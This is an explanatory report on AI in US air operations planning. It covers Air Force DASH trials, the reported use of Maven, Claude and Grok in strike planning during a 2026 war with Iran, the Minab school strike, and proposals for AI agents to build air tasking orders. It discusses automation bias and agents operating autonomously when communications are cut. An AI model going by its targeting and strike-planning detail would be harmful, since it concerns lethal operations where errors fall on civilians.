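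People typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports these figures and Ohlund's statement that the software was up to 90 percent faster. A cut from 19 minutes to one is about 95 percent, so here too the officials may have timed more than one thing.

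Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution about the comparison. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, given them one hour and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what the participants use at work, because approving new software for classified networks can take months. An experienced planner knows roughly what a real jammer or missile can do, but that knowledge is less useful when the data only approximate the real figures.

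The problems were new to both the people and the software, and both received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. This advantage would matter in a war, when staffs have to absorb unfamiliar information quickly.

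However, before the clock started, the company with the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its software could use. The software's time of under a minute left out this preparation, while the 19 minutes included the time people spent making sense of the material. In an operations center the data change all day, so a person or another program would have to keep preparing them.

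The 97 percent is also the score of the best of six tools from companies, while the 48 percent is for the human teams in general. Even if the tools and the teams were equally good on average, the best tool would usually beat the average team. The Air Force did not publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human team, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reported how the Air Force defined "viable and tactically valid", who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. "Viable" presumably means that the force could carry out the plan, and "tactically valid" that its tactics were sound. A plan could meet both standards and still be wasteful, for instance by using four escorts where two would do. Neither source gave the number of plans, either. A score of 97 percent could mean one failure among 33 plans or 30 among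 1,000, and the larger sample would be much stronger evidence.

A commander also needs only one valid plan. If people offer three, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 86 percent. The commander then has to identify a valid plan, which is hard when about half the options are invalid. A tool whose plans are valid 97 percent of the time makes that easier, but may also make people less careful about checking for the invalid 3 percent.

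The simulation largely left out weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH 2. The organizers added its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the tools may have had few chances to choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), and restricting the tools to a defined set of data probably helped.

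The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) also called for the trial to measure how many decision opportunities people missed and how confident they were in the results. Henley reported growing trust but gave no numbers for either measure. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was skeptical at first, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

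### Running competing tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the decisions from the first three trials in an event called the "Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint" (MASH). One company's tool recommended an action, another's chose the weapon and a third's added the support. The Air Force Research Laboratory built a program called an orchestrator to pass data between them in a common format. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) explains that users saw the same screen whichever tools were running.

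Linking tools this way can also pass mistakes from one tool to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and nothing downstream catches an error, the chain is right only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The Air Force has not published an error rate for the combined system. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed a significant increase in speed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

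The only figure came from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said the captain's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six in that time with the tools. This is one officer's estimate, and the team had also had a week of practice. But it appears to cover the whole job, including the human part, and the five- or sixfold speed-up is much closer to the sevenfold result of DASH 1 than to the 400-fold ratio of DASH 2.

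The next DASH trial took place in July 2026, and the Air Force announced it on September 8 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) is dated July 23, the last day scheduled in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026). The laboratory asked for tools to help keep assets in position and ready. It offered each company at most $36,000, so it was paying for a demonstration, not finished software.

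A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The orchestrator again connected competing companies' tools. The government owns the orchestrator, so the Air Force can replace one company's tool without depending on another company to connect it. This addresses the divided ownership that had hampered AOC 10.2, although connecting prototypes in an unclassified laboratory is much easier than connecting applications in daily use.

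Henley's announcement, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, included no performance figures, such as decision times, the share of valid plans or scores for people working alone. The laboratory could have produced some, since its software measured each run as it happened and showed the results to companies and operators. Without those results, nobody outside the program can check the Air Force's statement that AI can significantly speed up finding and attacking targets.

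### From single problems to a day's order

The trials show that software can attempt to choose the aircraft and support for a mission, a job that Kessel Run's applications mostly left to people. With well-prepared data, it can produce a usable first draft in under a minute. Planning a whole air tasking order is harder because its missions share aircraft, tankers and airspace.

On the way in, the bridge strike takes 28,000 of the northern tanker's 40,000 pounds of fuel. Suppose the software plans another strike that needs 20,000 pounds from the same tanker. Each plan is viable by itself, but together they need 8,000 pounds more than the tanker has. Judges who assess one plan at a time would pass both. The Air Force has not reported whether the tools in DASH 3 had to keep their plans consistent with each other.

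Even a high score leaves errors in a full order. If software planned 200 missions and each independently had a 97 percent chance of being valid, six would be faulty on average, and the chance that all 200 were valid would be about 0.2 percent. Planners could manage six errors if somebody found them before takeoff, though correcting one faulty mission could disrupt several valid ones.

Cutting the time to compose a mission from 19 minutes to one would save a planning team 60 hours of work over 200 missions. A real center would almost certainly save less, because its experienced planners are doing familiar work and many missions resemble the previous day's. The three-day cycle would not shorten by the same amount either, since much of that time goes to other steps.

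The Air Force has not published a direct test in which experienced attack planners and AI tools each build a full day's order from the same operational data, and judges assess the orders without knowing which came from the AI. The planners in such a test would use their normal software, so that the AI tools were compared with current practice.

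## AI in strike planning during the 2026 war with Iran

Between the simulated battles of September 2025 and May 2026, the US military used AI tools in its headquarters during a real air campaign. Operation Epic Fury began on February 28, 2026, when US and partner forces attacked Iranian command posts, air defenses, launch sites and airfields, according to Seapower's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026). US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, directed 38 days of major combat. Officials credit AI with speeding up the work but have published very little about what it did.

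### Why the campaign strained the tasking cycle

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. After ten days, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the total above 5,000 (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*). By March 21, US forces had struck more than 8,000 targets and made more than 8,000 combat flights (Minot Daily News, *Operation Epic Fury*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, gave final totals of over 10,200 sorties and over 13,500 strikes in his *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026).

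That averages about 270 sorties a day, a tenth of what the coalition planned for the first day of the 1991 war. The main problem was therefore the number of targets rather than the amount of flying. Each planned target needs vetting, a weapon and an approval, which normally takes about three days. A staff that plans 500 targets a day and has five orders in progress is handling about 2,500 targets at various stages. A single team reviewing 500 targets a day around the clock would have less than three minutes for each. As in 1991, the staff could prepare the opening strikes in advance but had to plan the later ones during the fighting.

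Many strikes also fell outside the plan. Cooper said in March that pilots were "dynamically hunting threats" and finding targets in real time.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but gives no source for the earlier figure.

### Maven and Claude

Maven is the software most often linked to the campaign. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and first used to search drone video for objects of interest. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir has been the main contractor since.

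The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. In Pentagon demonstrations, a user selects a target, sees which aircraft or weapons are nearby and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can rank the options. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

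In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) want similar tools for other military work, but they note that air tasking is much more complex than the Army's artillery and missile strikes. Planners of those strikes don't have to arrange tankers, escorts or return routes for the launchers.

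Officials have confirmed that the military used Maven in the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Epic Fury "leveraged" it to conduct strike missions against 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next. At one point users used about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Peak daily use was about 45 times its earlier level. Staffs clearly used language models heavily, but the Pentagon declined to give examples. High token use also doesn't necessarily mean that the models affected many decisions, because a program that rereads a long file at every step can use a huge number of tokens.

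Claude, Anthropic's language model, had supplied Maven's language features until then, according to CSIS. Accounts of what it contributed differ. The technology site The Decoder, summarizing reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, says Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. According to OODA Loop, the Post relied on three people familiar with the system. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) says Claude scanned and summarized documents.

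These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Post described Maven as a whole, and Maven could find objects in images long before it included a language model, so a target suggested by Maven did not necessarily come from Claude.

In a court filing of June 15, the Justice Department credited a different model, the military version of xAI's Grok, with enabling US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) quotes a sworn declaration by Stanley that gives the same figures. The department was arguing against a pollution lawsuit over the data centers that run xAI's models, so it had a reason to stress Grok's military value. The published extracts do not explain what the model did for those strikes.

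Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In response, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The military was therefore reportedly using Claude in the war while under orders to remove it. Cooper did not confirm this when he praised AI in a video on March 11. He mentioned "a variety" of tools but named none, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

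### Which steps used AI

In the table below, "documented" means an official has described the use in this war, "alleged" means the claim rests on news reports with unnamed sources, and "unknown" means public evidence is insufficient to tell whether the use occurred.

| Step | AI use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Documented in general, alleged in detail | Cooper said AI sifted data for commanders. The Post's sources described specific suggestions |
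| Ranking targets | Alleged | The same sources |
| Matching weapons | Alleged | The Guardian said Maven weighed stockpiles and past results |
| Composing the attack plan | Unknown | Maven can draft courses of action, but nobody has tied one to a master air attack plan |
| Writing the air tasking order | Unknown | No public source shows AI doing this |
| Changing the order in flight | Unknown | AI sent threat warnings to crews. No account shows it reassigning aircraft |
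| Assessing damage | Alleged | The Post, as quoted by Defense One |

Former officials told Albergotti that fixed targets come mostly from lists that people have compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. Maven may therefore have only been sorting existing records when it "suggested" a known barracks or radar station.

Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes a Maven feature for matching weapons to targets, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, which considers suitable ordnance, flying time and the position of friendly troops. Its task is close to the one in DASH 2, and neither covers tankers, escorts or jamming.

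No public source shows AI writing the air tasking order during Epic Fury. According to Defense One, the order comes at the end of a six-step planning process, and Maven probably shortened "at least some" of the steps leading to selection of a target. The center in Qatar has separate software for the order, KRADOS, and published accounts of the war do not connect the two. In July 2026, three months after the fighting, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still described the cycle as taking 72 hours. They wrote that the AI tools they proposed for it "do not exist", though parts might be in development. They consider data the main obstacle, since much of it is in slides and spreadsheets kept by individual units. An officer's paper listed in Air University's *Epic Fury* recommends AI planning to cut the cycle to 12 hours for coastal missions, which suggests the centers did not already have it.

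This evidence is not conclusive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that secrecy limits what they know about systems in use, and Palantir lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. A planner could have used a language model to draft part of an order without anyone outside the operations center knowing.

### The tool that warned aircrews

The most specific official account of AI in the war describes a tool for providing intelligence to crews already in the air. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee on May 12 that a small team had built it on the first day of the war, when Iranian defenses endangered MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft.

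The useful warnings were often Top Secret, so crews could not receive them directly. Staff took 20 to 30 minutes to produce a version at the lower Secret level and send it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. With the tool, nine people used AI "bots" to do this in two or three seconds, according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). A jet flying at 480 knots covers 160 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so under the old method a crew could easily have flown past a missile battery before the warning arrived.

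Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The command has not released the data, and it would be hard to prove which aircraft would otherwise have been lost. Iranian fire still brought down an F-15E and an A-10, and reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers, according to the same C4ISRNet article. Judging how well the tool worked would require knowing how many aircraft flew with the warnings and how many without.

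Crews received a warning and decided what to do about it. The tool did not plan strikes or alter the order. But Conley described people as "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", meaning they supervised the flow of intelligence rather than handling every message. That is more independence than officials have described for any AI used in choosing targets.

### The school in Minab

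On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts put the death toll as high as 175.

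The best-supported explanation so far begins with an outdated record, although critics soon blamed AI. The building had once belonged to the base, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to a New York Times account of the preliminary inquiry, cited by Defense One. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school (The Decoder).

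Albergotti's sources concluded in March that people were at fault. The compound was probably on CENTCOM's long-standing target list, and reviewers should have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. Comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school. On this account, more automated checking might have prevented the attack.

Later reporting by Bloomberg, summarized by EconoTimes, described a larger role for Maven. People involved in the military's internal review said that records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among its recommended sites for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts.

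Both accounts can be true if people left an error in a database, Maven reproduced it, and people approved the result. It is unclear whether the staff would have caught the mistake without Maven. Defense One argues that the system produced targets faster than people could check them. That is plausible at 1,000 targets a day, but its evidence is mainly that the check failed, and checks also failed before Maven existed, as when NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. To establish that AI contributed, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on this target, what Maven showed them, and what they would have seen in an ordinary target file.

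In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the debate over AI distracts from a badly designed process. Crootof notes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their positions. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if people tend to defer to machines (automation bias). In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had mislabeled the airliner as a fighter, although other data on board contradicted the label.

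### Official replies and investigations

Cooper has responded consistently to concerns about AI. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said on March 11, and he told a later briefing that people were "always in the loop" (The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). Stanley said that people and machines both make mistakes and should check each other. The White House responded to the wider charge that reliance on AI had caused targeting errors by maintaining that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

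Cooper responded to a claim Bloomberg did not make, that software launched strikes by itself. The reply does not address automation bias, since an officer can make the final decision by accepting a recommendation without reading it. David Deptula, who drew up the 1991 attack plan, told Schogol that the standard should be whether commanders keep "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force.

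On March 7, Trump blamed Iran for the strike on the school without offering evidence, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation (ProPublica). The military opened a formal investigation within days (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The findings have stayed secret. In July, lawmakers demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections (also covered in Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans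 to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). The Pentagon had announced no release date by October 23, and no release appears to have followed the November vote. There is therefore no published official finding on AI's role.

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also tightened its own review of planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so if it flags a school listed as a barracks, a person has to read the warning and fix the record.

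## Plans for AI agents in air operations centers

On February 18, 2026, ten days before the war with Iran began, Kessel Run announced that it was seeking new technology to modernize the Falconer system. Several companies want AI agents to do the planning in air operations centers. Such agents can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The tools in the Air Force's first three DASH trials each handled one kind of decision. Agents would connect those decisions, and in the more ambitious proposals they would draft a whole day's air tasking order and keep it up to date.

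### The next-generation program

Kessel Run's *Program Announcement* (2026) lists four interests: AI and machine learning, ways of combining and displaying data, stronger cybersecurity, and software designed for the cloud. Its only stated goal for AI is to "accelerate decision-making", and it doesn't mention agents. It also warns that integrating old systems with new ones is difficult, which had already been a major cause of AOC 10.2's failure.

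Kessel Run's formal *Request for Information* (2026) followed on February 26. It invited papers of up to 30 pages from companies that could act as systems integrator, the main contractor that makes everyone's software work together. Only companies certified to receive restricted technical data could see the statement of need and the technical questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the Air Force asked about agents. By late May the office was inviting companies to a June 11 briefing on what it now called a "Revolutionary" AOC.

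Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* reports that the system's cloud must meet at least Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for information classified Secret. Computers at the operations centers must also handle Secret data, the contractor needs a Top Secret facility clearance, and the system must keep working when cut off from the network. Because the largest AI models run in distant data centers, a disconnected operations center would need to run its agents on a smaller local model or plan without them.

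The Air Force may use an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. According to Washington Technology's *Air Force eyes OTAs, agile acquisition for next-gen air operations* (2026), the Air Force wants to get AI into use sooner, though it will probably buy long-term maintenance in the traditional way. One potential bidder asked how the government would prevent "pay-to-play relationships" with a few favored suppliers. The Air Force replied that it wanted as much competition as possible.

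The new program follows a contract that the technology company SAIC won in 2022 to maintain and modernize Falconer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the contract is worth $374 million and expires in summer 2027, while Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System* puts its value at $319 million.

Kessel Run's tentative schedule called for a draft request for proposals in August 2026, a final one in November and a contract in June 2027. Defense Daily later reported that the draft had moved to September and the final version to January. There is no clear public sign that the Air Force has issued either, although it could have restricted the draft to certified companies, as it did with the statement of need. It is therefore unknown what, if anything, the request will require of agents. If the award still follows the final request by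 seven months, as originally planned, it would come in August 2027, around the time SAIC's contract ends. Another delay would probably force the Air Force to extend that contract.

### How agents would build and revise an order

The public proposals are only sketches. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper by Scale AI, which sells AI systems and training data to the Pentagon, gives a fairly full account of how agents work. In this account, an agent repeatedly interprets the situation, acts, observes the result and updates its plan. A language model does most of the reasoning, and conventional software does the calculations and database searches. A coordinating program assigns tasks, keeps track of the goal and refers some decisions to people. Agents might produce the order for Day 10, which includes the invented bridge strike, roughly as follows.

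The coordinating agent reads the air component commander's directive and translates it into terms other software can use. It turns the task of stopping rail supply to the northern front into a value for the bridge and a deadline for striking it. The agent then gathers the approved target list, the restrictions that protect the nearby village, the aircraft each unit has offered, weapon stocks, tanker fuel and the airspace plan.

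Next it divides the work among agents. One might match aircraft to targets while another plans the tankers and a third arranges the airspace, each with access only to the data it needs. The agents pass difficult calculations to conventional tools. An optimizer searches for the best use of the tankers, and a simulator runs the strike against the enemy's missile battery many times to estimate losses. A rule-based checker tests the combined plan, for instance by adding up the fuel allocated from each tanker, and sends back anything that fails. The staff then receive several complete plans and a comparison. The commander can choose one, change it or reject them all.

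The agents go on monitoring the data. Suppose the tanker meant for the southern orbit breaks down early on Day 9, before the order goes out. The strike group needs 20,000 pounds of fuel on the way home, and the northern tanker will have only 12,000 left. An agent could draft three repairs:

- Drop the escorts. This cuts the group's total need from 48,000 pounds to 28,000, which the northern tanker can supply, but leaves the bombers exposed to enemy fighters.
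- Take 8,000 pounds from a lower-ranked mission, which may then have to be canceled.
- Delay the strike until another tanker is available, and move the jamming aircraft, the escorts and the airspace timings with it.

The first two repairs keep the northern tanker waiting for the bombers, which uses up fuel, so the agent would have to recalculate before offering them.

The closest known military prototype is Thunderforge, which Scale AI is building for the Defense Innovation Unit, the successor to DIUx. It combines AI agents with physics-based simulation to produce and revise courses of action. In January 2026, the US commands for the Pacific and Europe were testing it. Thunderforge is designed for large operational plans, which Scale AI says can take up to two years to write, so success with them would not show whether agents can produce a new air tasking order every day. *Agentic-AI tool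 aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes another agent-based tool and notes continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

The table sets the steps against the public evidence, most of it from the experiments and trials described earlier.

| Step | Demonstrated or in use | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guidance | COA-GPT planned a video-game battle from a written mission | Turning a full directive into values and limits |
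| Gather data | KRADOS shares aircraft and tanker records. Maven combines target data | Live records on every aircraft, crew and weapon stock |
| Divide work among agents | IFPV did this for a simulated strike, ASCEND for one drone flight | A team of agents planning a full day's order |
| Call optimizers and simulators | IFPV in simulation. Thunderforge is under test | Routine use for daily air tasking |
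| Check constraints | IFPV's validator checked one strike at a time | Checking fuel and airspace across hundreds of missions |
| Present options | DASH tools did so for single problems. APEX GEAR drafts several attack plans | Options for a real day's order in a working center |
| Watch for changes | No public demonstration on an air tasking order | Continuous monitoring of the whole plan |
| Draft revisions | DASH 3 included single problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base | Repairing every mission that a change affects |

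Most of the eight steps have therefore worked individually, usually in small or simulated cases, but nobody has publicly shown all eight working together on a real air tasking order.

### The case for agents

The simplest argument for AI agents is that planners spend too much of the cycle moving information around. Jonathan Hudgins of Google called the 72-hour cycle "a big juicy target" for AI in *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), a transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel. He said that staffs type in data by hand, make slides and work on version 12 of a document, and that Google's models could already do this work if the military let them onto its networks. Google has products to sell, but independent researchers heard similar accounts. At practically every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco contacted for their study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and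 Emerging Technology (CSET), somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system.

In their CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the cycle stage by stage and expect AI to help most with preparing the target list, allocating aircraft and producing the order. A 2005 study by three Air Force officers suggests that allocation takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could reduce that to a few hours, including time for review. They expect producing the order to become nearly a push-button job. They would leave weaponeering and detailed mission planning to experienced people, using software there only to collect information.

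By one count, the stages that AI could speed up total 60 hours of the 72-hour air tasking cycle. Because these stages overlap, they take only 48 hours of elapsed time, from 60 hours before execution to 12 hours before. Even if software did all of that work instantly and nobody needed time to review it, the cycle would still take 24 hours, with 12 at the start for guidance and 12 at the end for units to prepare.

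Flexibility may be worth more than speed. The target list closes 36 hours before execution. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the CSET researchers watched General Tommy Franks, the overall commander, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become priorities. The few aircraft held back for urgent targets could not hit them all, and adding them to the next day's order would have disrupted missions throughout it. Software that traced those disruptions in minutes could let staff make such changes.

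Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that FedEx, UPS and Amazon already solve this kind of problem, since they assign parcels to vehicles every day and rework the schedule when urgent ones arrive. The comparison is fair for handling late additions and allocating a limited fleet. But strike aircraft may need another aircraft to jam a radar at a precise time, and the enemy is trying to shoot them down, so a schedule that works for parcels may be far too tight for a strike package.

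Scale AI describes a more ambitious system, in which agents would "stitch together air tasking orders", ship movements, cyber operations and logistics into one plan and adjust it when part of it fails. Agents would make the first attempt at interpreting events and proposing a response, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". The company also believes faster decisions would deter enemies, much as the threat of overwhelming force did in the last century. It compares the advantage to making three chess moves for every one the opponent makes.

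The company has a commercial interest, since it holds the Thunderforge contract and its recommendations include new resources from Congress. The chess comparison also overstates the benefit of planning software. A staff that revises its plan three times before the first tanker takes off has still made only one move, and each revision may mean more work for the people loading the bombs.

### Doctrine, training and permissions

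Making officers comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions, Tucker reported in September 2026 in *Will airmen trust AI?* Scale AI's undated policy note, *Agentic Warfare*, suggests that doctrine define levels of authority at which an agent may advise, recommend or orchestrate, depending on the task, the headquarters and the consequences of a mistake. Planning and logistics could use more automation early on, while lethal actions would require more human judgment and legal review. Writing an air tasking order is planning but carrying it out is lethal, and the note doesn't explain which standard would apply.

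In training, commanders would learn to challenge an agent's output, recognize its typical failures and keep fighting when it stops working. The note recommends narrower tools with clear fallback procedures where communications are poor. *The Agentic Revolution in War* goes further, predicting that systems cut off by jamming may sometimes have to operate with full autonomy for long periods. The two positions are compatible if the autonomous systems have narrow jobs, but they could lead to quite different designs for a center.

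Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, told the AFA panel that the service should start with narrow decisions. If a tool becomes too complex too quickly, officers can no longer judge intuitively whether its output makes sense. Cropsey compared building trust in such tools to the way drivers learn to trust a navigation app after ignoring its advice a few times and regretting it. Drivers get that feedback within the hour, but a commander who rejects an agent's plan never finds out how it would have gone. Most of the evidence for trusting agents would therefore have to come from exercises and simulations.

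### Chinese and European work

Advocates often cite competition with China as a reason to hurry. Scale AI describes a Chinese military racing to build "command brains" and autonomous swarms, and a June 2026 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Chinese AI Agents Could Challenge Air and Space Operations, Planning*, covers the same threat. Direct evidence is harder to find. The CSET study describes China as experimenting with AI decision aids, but Ukraine and Israel as having adopted them. The best primary source on a Chinese planning agent is probably the research on IFPV, a strike planner from Zhengzhou University. It shows that Chinese researchers are working on teams of agents much like those proposed in the United States, but a university simulation is weak evidence of what the Chinese military uses.

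In Europe, Airbus is developing a framework for an "AI agent mesh" that would connect soldiers' handheld devices with computers in regional headquarters. Users would describe a task in their own words, and the framework would select which agents to combine. Airbus has defined about 90 agents. One selects relevant images, sensor data and text, and another sends drones or satellites to collect more. Results would appear on a map instead of in a chat window. The company hopes that splitting the work among specialized agents will prevent hallucinations and let users trace where an answer came from.

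Airbus presents all this as help with tactical decisions and does not mention air tasking orders. The German-led NATO trial in 2022 was closer to an operations center's work, although its agent produced only a limited air plan.

### Can the agents be relied on?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to automate much of the air tasking cycle. They would give large language models (LLMs) small jobs, such as drafting the special instructions or preparing versions of the order that allies are allowed to see, and leave the allocation of aircraft to scheduling algorithms. They oppose building "some massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM that 'does it all'". One of their main worries is that users often can't tell when AI has failed. There are few tools for detecting such failures automatically, and an image classifier can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

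Scale AI argues that designers can contain these errors by combining specialized agents with fixed rules, verification and thorough testing. The IFPV experiments give this some support, since the team of agents with a validator did better than a single language model. In the workflow above, however, an agent writes some of the checker's rules when it translates the commander's directive. If it ranks the commander's third priority first, the optimizer will send too many aircraft to the bridge and every later check will pass. An officer could compare the translation with the original before the optimizer runs, which would take little time because the directive is short compared with the order.

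Better models will probably misread guidance less often, but commanders would still need to know how often the remaining errors occur and how serious they are. Scale AI concedes that the standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature". In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's testers still lacked the data to judge even the Air Force's KRADOS, which makes far fewer choices than an agent would.

### The missing data

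The CSET study illustrates the problem of missing data with a target that requires four JASSM-ER cruise missiles. A squadron has two pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. The squadron may have the only record of whether those pilots are currently qualified to use the missile. An agent without that record could assign unqualified pilots, and the plan would still pass every check of range, fuel and timing.

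A reliable planner would need to know the condition of each aircraft, the qualifications of each crew member, and the fuel and exact types of weapon at each base. Units treat much of this information as paperwork, and some are reluctant to share it because outsiders might misunderstand the figures or find mistakes. The Pentagon identified the general problem about twenty years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again ordered the services to open up their data. Cropsey said the network infrastructure that would have to carry the data "sucks".

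Hudgins said Google already has a solution in a gateway that lets new programs query old databases. The Air Force is using it in a maintenance project. The gateway should work wherever a database exists, but someone first has to connect the spreadsheet on a squadron's computer and keep it current. Language models may help with this if the owners share their files, since the models can read untidy documents that older software can't. The CSET study includes handling such material among the basic functions of the tools it recommends.

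Shannon Pallone, who runs command-and-control programs for the Space Force, told the same panel that the military lacks the storage and bandwidth to keep all its data everywhere. Someone has to decide which records each site receives. A center cut off from the network would plan with the last records it received, so its agents would need to show planners how old each record is.

Shared data would remove some dangers of the present system. If a target is added to the no-strike list while one headquarters is still working from an old spreadsheet, aircraft could bomb a protected site. A single up-to-date list would prevent that. It would not have corrected the outdated record reportedly behind the strike on the school in Minab. Planners may also be less likely to look for such errors if they believe the software has already checked everything.

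Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose training, certification and better screen design to counter such overreliance. They also warn that leaders impressed by quick results may cut the people and time available for difficult judgments. Such cuts would be a particular problem in a center that has to work while disconnected, because if its agents failed, a smaller staff with less recent practice would have to build the order without them.

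## Changing the order after it is published

If a tanker breaks down before an air tasking order (ATO) is published, the staff can change the plan within the operations center. After publication, squadrons have planned their flights around the order, so every change has to reach people outside the center, some of them already in the air.

### From the order to a flight plan

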